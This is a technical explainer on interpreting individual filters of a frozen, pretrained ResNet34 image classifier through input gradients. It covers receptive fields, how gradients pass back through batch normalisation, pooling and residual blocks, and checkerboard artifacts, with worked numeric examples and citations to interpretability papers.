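# Using input gradients to find what a filter in a frozen, pretrained ResNet34 responds to

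## What filters, activations and input gradients are in ResNet34

ResNet34 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, and ResNet34 is the one with 34 layers of learned weights. Like other convolutional networks, it contains thousands of small pattern detectors called filters. Training sets their weights, but nobody chooses what each filter should detect, so anyone who wants to know has to find out afterwards. One way is to compute how a filter's output on an image would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The result is an input gradient, which has one number for every pixel value in the image. Displayed as a picture, it shows where small changes to the image would most affect the filter's output.

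### The layers and the pretrained weights

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small block of weights, the filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, and the sums form a grid called the filter's activation map. A filter extends through the full depth of its input, so a filter in ResNet34's first layer has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, and a 3 × 3 filter whose input is 64 activation maps has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576.

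During training, batch normalisation subtracts from each activation map its mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In evaluation mode it uses stored statistics instead, so it just multiplies each map by one constant and adds another. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative value with zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window.

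A residual block combines these steps. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the standard public implementation, the order is convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, convolution, batch normalisation. The block then adds its input to the result and applies a last ReLU, giving y = ReLU(F(x) + x), where F is that sequence and x is the input, carried by the shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues designed the block this way because adding layers to a network without shortcuts could increase its error. Without shortcuts, their 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. With shortcuts, the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%.

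The network has the same layout in the 2015 paper and the torchvision code. "Stride" is the number of input positions the filter or window moves between one placement and the next.

| Part | Contents | Filters per convolution | Size of each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | one 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 64 | 112×112 |
| maxpool | 3×3 max-pooling, stride 2 | – | 56×56 |
| layer1 | 3 residual blocks | 64 | 56×56 |
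| layer2 | 4 residual blocks | 128 | 28×28 |
| layer3 | 6 residual blocks | 256 | 14×14 |
| layer4 | 3 residual blocks | 512 | 7×7 |
| avgpool, fc | average of each map, then 1,000 class scores | – | 1×1 |

ResNet34's 34 layers are conv1, two convolutions in each of 16 blocks, and the classifier. The 33 convolutions have 7,616 filters in total. These counts exclude the three 1×1 convolutions that resize the shortcut at the start of layer2, layer3 and layer4.

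Because the shortcut addition goes map by map, the 18th map leaving a block is the 18th map that entered it plus a correction, except where a 1×1 convolution mixes the maps on the shortcut. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, trained a ResNet34 and collected the image patches that most strongly activated channel 18 at several depths. The channel's characteristics stayed similar from layer to layer, which they attributed to the shortcuts. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, saw a related effect in the larger ResNet50. Of the nine images that most excited channel 1660, one showed a tandem bicycle after the first block of the last stage, six after the next block and all nine after the last. They picked that channel because it was interesting, so the example shows that such refinement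 happens but not how often. A reading for a filter in a block's second convolution is the filter's own output only if it is taken before the addition, because the sum also includes the values from the shortcut.

"Pretrained" means that someone has already fitted the weights, here to give the right label the highest score on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels. PyTorch's *resnet34* documentation lists a weight file with 21,797,672 parameters and gives its ImageNet accuracy as 73.314%, counting only the network's first guess for each image. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet34.a2_in1k* describes another weight file, fitted with a different optimiser and loss. Filter numbers do not carry over between such files. Channel 18 in the network that Kobayashi and Shouno trained has no particular relation to channel 18 in torchvision's. A claim about "filter 18"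 therefore needs to specify the weight file and the layer.

### One filter, many units

For a 224×224 pixel image, a filter in conv1 produces 12,544 values, a filter in layer2 produces 784 and a filter in layer4 produces 49. Each value is the output of a unit, which is one filter at one position. People often use "unit" and "filter" interchangeably, which causes confusion because each unit responds to a particular region of the image, while all the units of a filter respond to the same pattern.

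The architecture alone determines which pixels can affect a unit. These pixels form a square, the unit's theoretical receptive field, whose size follows from the kernel sizes and strides of the layers up to that point. At any given position, all 128 filters of a convolution in layer2 have the same square, whatever their learned weights, so the square can't be used to tell the filters apart. The pixels with a noticeable effect cover less than the full square, according to the survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018). A filter is applied at every position, so a high value at its upper left unit on one image doesn't mean that the filter responds to the upper left corner of images.

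Finding what a filter responds to means finding which pixels affect a given unit and what arrangement of light and colour within those pixels raises its value. To study the arrangement, Kobayashi and Shouno ran ImageNet's validation images through the network, cut out the receptive field each time, ranked the patches by a given filter's activation, and averaged all patches with a positive activation. Using these patches and synthetic images, they found some filters selective for edges of a certain orientation and others selective for contrasts between opposed colours. In higher layers, the averages showed only broad tendencies. Each patch includes the full square receptive field, so it does not show which pixels inside the square contributed to the activation. An input gradient can help identify those pixels.

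### The gradient as a local set of weights

The usual account of the method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They begin with a model simple enough to need no method at all. Write the image I as one long list of numbers and suppose the score is linear:

S(I) = wᵀI + b

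Each pixel value i has a weight wᵢ in w. Raising that value by δ changes the score by wᵢδ in every image, so the size of wᵢ measures how strongly the score depends on that pixel value.

A deep network's score is not linear in the image. Close to one particular image I₀, however, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with a linear function:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w now acts as the weights, but it holds only near I₀ and changes from image to image. Its large entries mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues applied this to class scores but note that gradient methods work for activations in any layer. To study a filter, one replaces S with the filter's activation.

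An invented unit with two input pixels, p and q, has activation a = max(0, 2p − q − 1). At p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the activation is 0.6 and the gradient is (2, −1). Brightening p by 0.05 raises the activation to 0.7, and so does darkening q by 0.1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a positive gradient entry means a more intense pixel raises the score locally, and a negative entry means a dimmer one does. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the ReLU outputs zero and both derivatives are zero, although the unit's weights have not changed.

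Like the toy unit, ResNet34's activations in evaluation mode are built only from weighted sums, constants, ReLUs and maxima. The linear formula is therefore exact as long as a change is too small to switch any ReLU on or off or to alter which value is largest in any max-pooling window. Because the network has so many ReLUs, the range of such changes may be very narrow.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by going through the layers in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues give the rules. At a convolution, the gradient passes back through the same weights, flipped. At a ReLU, it passes unchanged where the input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. At max-pooling, it goes only to the position that held the maximum. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode multiplies it by a constant, and the addition at the end of a residual block sends a copy down each branch. One forward and one backward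 pass give the derivatives for all 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values.

Training also uses backpropagation, but to compute gradients with respect to the weights. Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, a university lecture on deep learning, stresses that here the gradient is taken with respect to the image, and his code calls a PyTorch function that does not change the stored weight gradients. Input gradients can still be computed when the weights are frozen, because freezing stops updates to the weights but the backward pass still runs through them.

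### Choosing one number to differentiate

Backpropagation starts from a single number, but a filter's activation map in layer2 has 784 units. Differentiating all of them with respect to the input would give about 118 million derivatives, too many to inspect. The analyst therefore has to reduce the map to a scalar first, and the choice of scalar affects the resulting gradient image.

The simplest option is to take the gradient of one unit at a fixed position, often the centre. This gradient is zero outside the unit's receptive field, so it is easy to locate in the image.

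Another option is to differentiate the sum of the filter's activation map, or its mean, which gives the same gradient at a different scale. The gradient of the sum adds up the gradients of all the units, so it can cover the whole image, but the units' gradients can also cancel. For example, if a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, with weights −1 and +1, increasing an interior pixel raises one unit and lowers the next by the same amount. The gradient of the sum is therefore zero at every interior pixel, however sharp the edges in the image. A ReLU prevents some of this cancellation because only units with positive values then contribute to the gradient.

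The third option is the largest value in the map. Its gradient is that of the unit with this value, whose position depends on the image. Chu and colleagues searched all positions in all ImageNet validation images for the highest activation of each ResNet50 channel. Their backward pass was guided backpropagation, which also discards negative gradients at every ReLU, so their pictures are not plain input gradients.

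Kobayashi and Shouno compared two choices of scalar on ResNet34, using a related technique that starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts it along the gradient to make the scalar as large as possible. When the scalar was the value of the centre unit, the images resembled the averages of real patches that they had computed separately. When it was the mean of the map, the images looked better but varied with the experimental conditions. This is some reason to prefer a single unit, whether at the centre or at the maximum, when the aim is to say what a filter responds to and where.

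### From three colour values to one map

Each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, but a grey-scale map shows only one value per pixel, so the three must be combined. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude, M = max |w|, where w is the derivative and the maximum is over the three colours. Fleuret sums the three derivatives in one example and their magnitudes in another.

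These rules can give very different values for the same pixel. If its derivatives are 0.5 for red, −0.4 for green and −0.1 for blue, the maximum rule gives 0.5, the sum of magnitudes gives 1.0, and the plain sum gives 0. A filter that responds to red against green would probably produce derivatives like these, so a plain sum could leave its map nearly blank. Kobayashi and Shouno found colour-opponent filters of this kind in ResNet34.

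Taking magnitudes avoids the cancellation but loses the sign. This may matter little for class scores. Smilkov and colleagues (2017), as reproduced by Fleuret, report that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one would give gradients of opposite sign. For a filter, the sign is often the interesting part, since it separates the pixels that should be brighter from those that should be darker. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which deals with weather and climate models, recommends keeping the sign because one can then amplify a highlighted feature and see whether the output moves as expected. A signed display usually shows zero as mid-grey or shows the three colour channels separately.

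### Sensitivity and contribution

A bright spot in a gradient map shows where the activation is most sensitive, meaning where a small change to a pixel would change the activation most. Those pixels did not necessarily produce the activation. A pixel's contribution is the share of the present activation that it accounts for, and it is measured in units of output, whereas sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) illustrates the difference with the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂), which equals 1 when both inputs are zero. At that point the derivative is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so the output is sensitive only to X₁, but the whole value of 1 comes from the cosine term.

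A common way to estimate a pixel's contribution is to multiply its derivative by its value. This can reverse the ranking given by the derivatives alone, even in a linear model. In an investment example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), one asset returns 1.05 per unit invested and the other returns 10, but the first accounts for more of the total because more was invested in it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses the same product for hidden channels. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the image through selected channels only, then multiplies the result by the input. The resulting map shows what those channels pass on to the classification rather than what activates them.

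For the toy unit at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the products are 1.8 and −0.2. They add up to 1.6, but the activation is 0.6 because the formula also includes a constant of −1. ResNet34's convolutions have no such constants, but its batch normalisation layers add shifts that have the same effect, so the products generally don't add up to a filter's activation either.

The product also depends on which colour counts as zero. The preprocessing for torchvision's weights subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel: 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel of that brownish grey enters the network as three zeros, so its estimated contribution is zero even if making it lighter or darker would sharply change the filter's activation.

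## A first-layer filter, where the gradient is the filter itself

Only the 64 filters of conv1 work directly on pixels, so we can work out their input gradients from the stored weights, without a backward pass. We can then follow how batch normalisation, ReLU and max-pooling each change those gradients.

### One unit before the ReLU

A conv1 filter moves across the image in steps of two pixels. Padding adds three rows or columns of zeros on every side, so the filter's centre can reach the edge of the image. The unit in row r and column c, counting from 0, has the value

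z(r, c) = Σ K(k, i, j) · x(k, 2r − 3 + i, 2c − 3 + j)

Here K is the kernel, the filter's 147 weights, and x is the preprocessed image. The sum runs over the three colours k and over i and j from 0 to 6. For the unit at row 56 and column 56, the formula gives pixel rows 109 to 115 and columns 109 to 115 of the 224×224 crop that enters the network, not of the original photograph.

Each pixel value inside this square occurs once in the sum, multiplied by one weight, so the derivative with respect to it is that weight. The input gradient is therefore the kernel, laid over the square, with zeros at the other 150,381 pixel values. The gradient does not depend on x, so it is the same for a photograph of a dog and an all-black image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) notes that averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image, a common way to clean up gradient maps, changes nothing for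 a linear function such as this.

The gradient for a unit at the border contains only part of the kernel. The unit at row 0 and column 0 covers rows −3 to 3 and columns −3 to 3. The negative rows and columns are padding, so only the lower right 4×4 corner of the kernel falls on the image.

Conv1 is a convenient test for gradient code because the right answer is known in advance. The gradient backpropagated from one unit should equal the stored kernel, up to rounding. The test is best done on the output of the convolution. In PyTorch's ResNet code, the ReLU works in place and overwrites the output of batch normalisation in memory, so a saved reference to that output will later hold the values after the ReLU.

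### Batch normalisation, preprocessing and ReLU

In evaluation mode, batch normalisation turns z into

y = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance of the filter's activation map, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only z depends on the image, so the gradient of y is the kernel times γ/√(σ² + ε). (In training mode, μ and σ² would depend on the image too.) If γ is 0.3 and the square root is 0.6, the factor is 0.5 and halves every weight. The picture stays the same apart from its contrast.

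A negative γ would swap light and dark. Training starts with γ at 1, but nothing in the code keeps it positive. A stored kernel therefore shows which side of an edge should be bright only when the sign of γ is known. The size of a kernel's weights is also a poor guide to how strongly its filter responds, because doubling them all would double the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by.

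So far the gradient has been with respect to the preprocessed image. The preprocessing that PyTorch specifies subtracts the colour averages, which doesn't affect the gradient, and then divides by a standard deviation of 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. The gradient with respect to raw pixels between 0 and 1 is therefore the filter's weights multiplied by about 4.37 for red, 4.46 for green and 4.44 for blue. This changes the colour balance by about 2%, too little to see, but makes the gradient more than four times as large. If the raw pixels run from 0 to 255 instead, the factors are all about 0.017, so gradient sizes are comparable only when the gradients are taken with respect to the same version of the image.

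The ReLU then passes the rescaled kernel if y is positive and blocks it otherwise. Each unit therefore has only two possible gradient maps, the rescaled kernel or all zeros, and the image determines only which one appears.

### After max-pooling

Each max-pooling window covers nine conv1 units. For the pooled unit at row 28 and column 28, these lie in conv1 rows and columns 55 to 57, which cover pixel rows and columns 107 to 117, so the pooled unit's theoretical receptive field is an 11×11 square. On any one image, though, only the conv1 unit with the largest value receives a gradient, so the gradient map contains a single 7×7 kernel somewhere inside that square. The kernel has nine possible positions, spaced two pixels apart, and each leaves 72 of the square's 121 pixels at zero.

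Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the same information to project activations back to pixels. They recorded the position of each maximum, which they called a switch, and sent the signal back through it. They point out that the projection of a single activation resembles a small piece of the input image because the switches are specific to that image. For a pooled conv1 unit, the switch affects the kernel's position but not its appearance.

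If all nine placements were equally common over many images, the kernel would always cover the central 3×3 pixels of the 11×11 square, but would cover a given corner pixel only one time in nine. So even after two layers, the edge of the theoretical receptive field probably matters much less than its centre.

### Summing over all positions

If the analyst differentiates the sum of the filter's whole activation map before the ReLU, the gradient at each pixel, for each colour, is the sum of one weight from every unit that covers the pixel. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so the number of these units depends on the pixel's position. Away from the border, kernel rows 1, 3 and 5 cover pixels in even rows, and kernel rows 0, 2, 4 and 6 cover pixels in odd rows. The same holds for columns, so each gradient value is the sum of 9, 12 or 16 of the 49 weights for that colour.

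*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) gives the general rule for how many outputs an input feeds. Along each axis, the number is the filter size divided by the stride, rounded down for some inputs and up for others. For conv1, this is 7/2, so each input feeds three or four outputs along each axis.

If all the weights were equal, the counts alone would make some pixels up to 16/9 times as influential as others. Real kernels contain both positive and negative weights, so the result can look quite different. For example, an invented filter that responds to a thin, light vertical line has the weights 0, −1, −1, 4, −1, −1, 0 in each of its seven rows, for all three colours.

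| Pixel row | Pixel column | Weights received per colour | Gradient of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 9 | +6 |
| even | odd | 12 | −6 |
| odd | even | 12 | +8 |
| odd | odd | 16 | −8 |

The entire map consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately positive and negative. It looks the same for every image, and someone who did not know about the stride might conclude that the filter detects fine stripes.

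The gradient can form a grid even when every pixel receives the same number of weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 kernel with stride 2, where each pixel receives one weight. Three of the weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. For a 16×16 input, the gradient of the summed output is a regular grid, with −1 at one pixel in each 2×2 block and 1 at the other three.

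With a ReLU before the sum, only active units contribute, so the map does depend on the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyses a one-layer network of this kind with 3×3 filters, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units around it are active. The same reasoning applies to conv1. In a uniform patch of sky, all the units have the same value, so the map shows either the full grid or nothing. Where the sky meets a roof, only some units are active, so the gradient differs from that in the surrounding areas. The roof's outline can therefore appear in the map even if the filter doesn't specifically detect outlines.

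### Checkerboards in trained networks

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces such grids in gradients to the backward pass of a convolution, which spreads each value of a small map over a square in a larger one. The squares overlap unevenly whenever the stride does not divide the filter size. In conv1, away from the image's edges, pixels along one axis alternate between being covered by 4 squares and by 3, so in two dimensions the most-covered pixels lie under 16 squares and the least-covered under 9.

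Further into ResNet34, the first block of layer2, layer3 and layer4 each contains a 3×3 convolution with stride 2, and a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 on the shortcut. By the same arithmetic, the four positions in each 2×2 block of the 3×3 convolution's input receive 1, 2, 2 and 4 of its nine weights, a ratio of up to 4 to 1. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) that a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 uses only a quarter of its input positions, so the other three quarters get no gradient through it. The positions it uses are in even rows and even columns, and these receive only one weight from the 3×3 convolution. The shortcut therefore partly evens out the number of weights each position receives, although the weights of the two paths are unrelated.

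In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) looked for the pattern in torchvision's pretrained ResNets and their variants. For each test image in a bird dataset, they computed the gradient of the last stage's central position, averaged over its filters, and discarded negative values. They then averaged the results over the images. For ResNeXt-101, a much larger relative of ResNet34, the average was a blurred spot with a checkerboard inside it. They then padded the odd-sized stride-2 kernels with zeros to an even size, for example from 7×7 to 8×8, and trained the network further. The checkerboard disappeared, but accuracy fell slightly, from 95.28% to 94.07% for ResNet-101 on a set of object photographs.

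The checkerboard in the gradient correctly shows that the network is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, but this difference comes from where the network applies its filters. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can show which pixels affect the output but are unsuitable for judging how important a pixel is in itself.

The evidence for checkerboard artifacts in ResNet34 is mixed. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues explained the pretrained torchvision network's class scores with DeepLift, which compares activations with those for a reference image. Maps computed at layer1, layer2 and layer3 had a strong checkerboard, but maps at the input were smooth, possibly because many stride-1 convolutions lie between the 3×3 stride-2 layers and the pixels. Odena and colleagues found that stride-1 convolutions dampen these artifacts. Conv1 has a milder ratio and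 may add too little checkerboard to be visible.

Herdt and colleagues also tested a fix that doesn't change the network's predictions. During the backward pass through a stride-2 convolution, they averaged four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. For plain gradients in ResNet34's hidden layers, this reduced total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, by 18.7%. They did not apply it to conv1, because their maps stopped at deeper layers. For the summed conv1 map before the ReLU, the same averaging would give every interior pixel the same value, a quarter of the sum of all 49 weights. The picture would be blank because the grid was the only pattern in it.

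Max-pooling is another source of noise. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that fine-grained noise in a ResNet50's gradients jumped at each max-pooling layer, in both trained and untrained networks, and that average pooling reduced it. Their network had several max-pooling layers between its blocks. Torchvision's ResNet34 has only one, right after conv1, but it may still matter. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) used torchvision's ResNet18, whose first layers have the same design as ResNet34's, but removed the pooling layer because it made the gradient maps too noisy to use. The paper also replaced the 7×7 convolution with a 3×3 one of stride 1 to get more specific maps, but it does not show the data behind that choice.

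### What trained first-layer filters look like

A conv1 kernel has three colour channels, so you can display it as a 7×7 colour picture. If the weights are positive on the left, negative on the right and similar in all three colours, the picture shows a vertical edge in black and white. The filter outputs roughly zero for a uniform patch and a high value for a patch that is light on the left and dark on the right. If the red weights are positive where the green ones are negative, the filter responds to a contrast between red and green.

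Trained networks tend to contain both kinds, as Kobayashi and Shouno's ResNet34 did. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) describes the 96 first-layer kernels of AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. Its designers split it across two graphics processors, and the kernels on one were mostly colourful, while those on the other were mostly colourless edge detectors. A later version trained on a single processor has both kinds mixed.

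Filter size and stride also affect what the filters learn. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11×11 with stride 4. Zeiler and Fergus saw that these filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. With 7×7 filters and stride 2, which ResNet34's conv1 also uses, they got more distinctive filters and fewer with no recognisable pattern.

Fu points out that the best input for a first-layer filter is the kernel itself, up to a positive factor. This is true among patches with the same total contrast. If the only limit is that each pixel value must stay between black and full brightness, the best patch has every value with a positive weight at its maximum and every value with a negative weight at its minimum, however small the weight.

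### Why this stops working after conv1

A filter in layer1's first convolution has 64 channels, one for the pooled activation map of each conv1 filter, instead of three for red, green and blue, so there is no natural way to show it as a picture. A large weight in channel 12 means that the filter's value rises with the output of conv1 filter 12, but we can interpret that weight only if we know what conv1 filter 12 responds to.

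Fu describes a workaround that adds up the first-layer kernels, each multiplied by the weight the second-layer filter gives it. The sum is a picture in pixels, but it ignores the ReLU between the layers. Suppose a second-layer filter gives a weight of 1 to each of two first-layer filters with kernels K and −K, which detect light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges. The kernels add up to zero, so the picture is blank. But if s is the response of K to a patch, the second-layer filter computes max(0, s) + max(0, −s), the absolute value of s, so it responds to both kinds of edge.

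Fu found something similar in AlexNet by keeping only the inputs to filter 132 of the second convolution that came from two first-layer filters with opposite contrast preferences. The filter then produced almost identical activation maps for a square and its contrast-reversed copy.

The input gradient includes the effect of the ReLU. In the example with K and −K, the gradient equals K on an image where s is positive and −K on an image where s is negative. Either gradient shows the edge, but not that the filter also responds to the opposite contrast.

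## A second-stage filter traced back to a 179-pixel square

The filter belongs to the second convolution of layer2's last block. It has 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights, but these multiply the outputs of other filters, and 14 convolutions and a max-pooling layer lie between it and the image, so unlike a conv1 filter, it doesn't correspond to a fixed pattern of pixels. We can still calculate exactly which pixels can affect each of its units, and a backward pass gives the gradient for those pixels on a particular image.

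### Size and position of the receptive field

Two numbers are enough to find the theoretical receptive field's size: the side of the square in pixels, and the jump, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units. Both start at 1 for the image itself. A convolution or pooling layer changes them as follows:

new size = old size + (kernel size − 1) × old jump

new jump = old jump × stride

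A kernel of size 3 covers three neighbouring units of the layer below. The first covers a square of the old size, and each of the other two extends that square by one jump. ReLUs, additions and batch normalisation in evaluation mode don't combine different positions, so they leave the size and the jump unchanged. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives an equivalent rule that runs from the last layer back to the image. Le and Borji give both versions but call the result the "effective receptive field", a name that most papers use for something smaller.

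For ResNet34, the rule gives these values at the end of each part:

| Part | Calculation | Size | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 1 + 6 × 1 | 7 | 2 |
| maxpool | 7 + 2 × 2 | 11 | 4 |
| layer1 | 11 + 6 × (2 × 4) | 59 | 4 |
| layer2 | 59 + 2 × 4 + 7 × (2 × 8) | 179 | 8 |
| layer3 | 179 + 2 × 8 + 11 × (2 × 16) | 547 | 16 |
| layer4 | 547 + 2 × 16 + 5 × (2 × 32) | 899 | 32 |

The first convolution in layer2 adds 8 pixels, because the jump at its input is still 4. Its stride of 2 doubles the jump, so the remaining seven convolutions add 16 pixels each. More layers don't always mean a larger square. ResNet50's is only 483 pixels, according to Araujo and colleagues, because each of its blocks has one 3×3 convolution where ResNet34's have two.

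A signal can pass through a block's convolutions or take the shortcut around them, so the seven blocks up to the end of layer2 allow 2⁷ = 128 routes. The route that takes every shortcut has a receptive field of 11 pixels, the same as after max-pooling, and only the route through all the convolutions has the full 179. Because all routes in ResNet34 have the same centre and the same jump, the largest of their fields is the filter's theoretical receptive field. Pixels near the centre lie on more routes, which is one reason why the effective receptive field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

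We also need the square's position. Every kernel in ResNet34 has an odd size k and padding of (k − 1)/2 on each side, so the first unit in any map is centred on pixel 0 and the others are centred on multiples of the jump. In layer2's 28×28 maps, the unit at row 14 and column 14 is centred on pixel 14 × 8 = 112 in both directions. The square extends (179 − 1)/2 = 89 pixels to each side of that centre, covering pixels 23 to 201.

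Tracing the rows backwards gives the same answer. The unit depends on rows 7 to 21 of the output of layer2's first convolution, rows 13 to 43 of layer1's output, rows 7 to 49 of the pooled maps, rows 13 to 99 of conv1's output, and finally pixel rows 23 to 201.

This square contains 32,041 pixels, or 64% of a 224×224 image, so it narrows down the location far less than conv1's 7×7 square did. Only 25 of the 784 units, those in rows 12 to 16 and columns 12 to 16, have their full receptive field inside the image. The top-left unit is centred on pixel (0, 0), so its receptive field covers only 90×90 image pixels.

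The limits are useful for checking code. If the gradient of the unit at row 14, column 14 is nonzero outside pixels 23 to 201, something is wrong. A likely cause is that the network is still in training mode, where batch normalisation makes every unit depend on the entire image, as Araujo and colleagues point out.

### The backward pass through one block

Suppose we want the gradient of the block's output in channel c at row 14 and column 14. Backpropagation goes through the block's operations in reverse:

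1. We set the gradient to 1 for the chosen unit and to 0 for the other 100,351 values in the block's output.
2. The last ReLU passes the 1 if its input was positive. Otherwise the 1 becomes 0 and the whole gradient map will be blank.
3. The addition sends one copy of the 1 along the shortcut and another into the second batch normalisation.
4. The second batch normalisation multiplies its copy by γ/√(σ² + ε), the constant for channel c.
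5. The second convolution multiplies the result by each of the filter's 1,152 weights. This gives one value for each of 128 channels at rows 13 to 15 and columns 13 to 15.
6. The inner ReLU sets these values to zero wherever its own input was not positive on this image.
7. The first batch normalisation multiplies each channel by that channel's constant.
8. The first convolution spreads every remaining value over 3×3 positions and 128 channels and adds up the overlaps. There are now up to 5 × 5 × 128 = 3,200 nonzero values, in rows 12 to 16 and columns 12 to 16.
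9. The copy that took the shortcut is still 1. It joins the value for channel c at row 14 and column 14.

The flipped kernels in Simonyan and colleagues' rule for convolutions matter in step 8, where several units send gradients to the same input. In the forward pass, a kernel's top left weight multiplies the input above and to the left of the unit. From that input's position, the unit is below and to the right. Adding up the gradients from all the units around an input therefore requires the weights in reverse order.

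Suppose a block has one channel and one weight per convolution. The weights are 0.5 and −0.6, and the two normalisations multiply by 2 and 0.5. When both ReLUs are on, the slope through the convolutions is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.6) × 0.5 = −0.3, and the shortcut adds 1, so the derivative of the block's output with respect to its input is 0.7. If only the inner ReLU is off, the shortcut alone contributes and the derivative is 1. If the last ReLU is off, the derivative is 0.

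The block's input is the output of the block before it, so the same steps repeat. Only the first block of layer2 differs. Its shortcut contains a 1×1 convolution and a batch normalisation, which turn the copy on the shortcut into 64 values, one for each channel of layer1, instead of leaving it unchanged.

After the three blocks of layer1, the gradient passes back through max-pooling to conv1, where every unit that receives a gradient adds a scaled copy of its 7×7 kernel to the map. So the gradient map of any later filter in ResNet34 is a sum of overlapping copies of the same 64 conv1 kernels. The positions and weights of the copies vary from filter to filter.

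### Which value counts as the activation

For a filter in a block's second convolution, "the filter's activation" can mean the output of the convolution, the output of the batch normalisation after it, or the block's output after the addition and the last ReLU.

The first two differ little if γ is positive, because the same images rank highest either way. If γ is negative, the ranking reverses, and the images with the highest convolution outputs are those on which the filter lowers its channel the most. The normalised output is the better choice because it is what the block adds to the channel.

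The block's output also includes what earlier blocks contributed to the same channel. If the shortcut brings in 3.0 and the filter's normalised output is −0.5, the block's output is 2.5. That may be high enough to put the image among the channel's top images, even though the filter reduced the value. In the last block of layer2, the shortcut value also has a smaller receptive field than the filter's own output, a 147-pixel square rather than a 179-pixel one.

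How much this matters probably varies from channel to channel. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied it in torchvision's pretrained ResNet18, which has the same kind of blocks as ResNet34 but fewer of them. For each channel of a block, he generated one image that strongly activated the value on the shortcut and another that strongly activated the normalised output of the second convolution. He then compared how the block's final output responded to the two:

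mix ratio = output for the shortcut's image / output for the convolution's image

A high ratio means the earlier pattern passes through the block, and a low ratio means the block replaces it with a new one. At a ratio near 1, the output responds about equally to both patterns. Replacement was most common in the blocks at the start of a stage, where the shortcut has a 1×1 convolution. Most other blocks had a wider spread of ratios, but in the network's last block nearly every channel had a low ratio.

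Longon also found that channels with a high ratio tended to have smaller weights in the second convolution and its batch normalisation. If ResNet34 behaves similarly, a filter with unusually small weights in those layers contributes little to its channel, and the channel's top images mostly reflect earlier blocks.

Sometimes the two values that a block adds seem to represent one pattern at two sizes. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, searched for channels where enlarging the shortcut's preferred image increased the convolution's response, and where the block's responses to the shortcut's and the convolution's preferred images were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In the second block of layer2, 23 of the 128 channels met both conditions, as did 46 of the 256 in the second block of layer3. The patterns in layer3 included cylinders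 at a certain angle and a spotted texture. For these channels, the top nine ImageNet images for the shortcut and for the convolution had none in common, while the top nine for the block's output were often a mixture of both, plus some new ones.

The evidence that these channels matter for recognising objects at different sizes is weaker. Longon replaced their outputs with constants and measured the network's accuracy on enlarged and normal images. Relative to doing the same to randomly chosen channels, this reduced accuracy more on enlarged images than on normal ones, but the effect was small. The search used only synthetic images, and in the 2024 paper he had warned that such criteria probably let in false positives.

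The simplest remedy is to compute separate gradients for the value on the shortcut and the filter's normalised output. The block adds these two values, so their gradient maps sum to the map for the block's output as long as the last ReLU is on. If most of the sensitivity comes from the shortcut, the map for the block's output is weak evidence about the filter.

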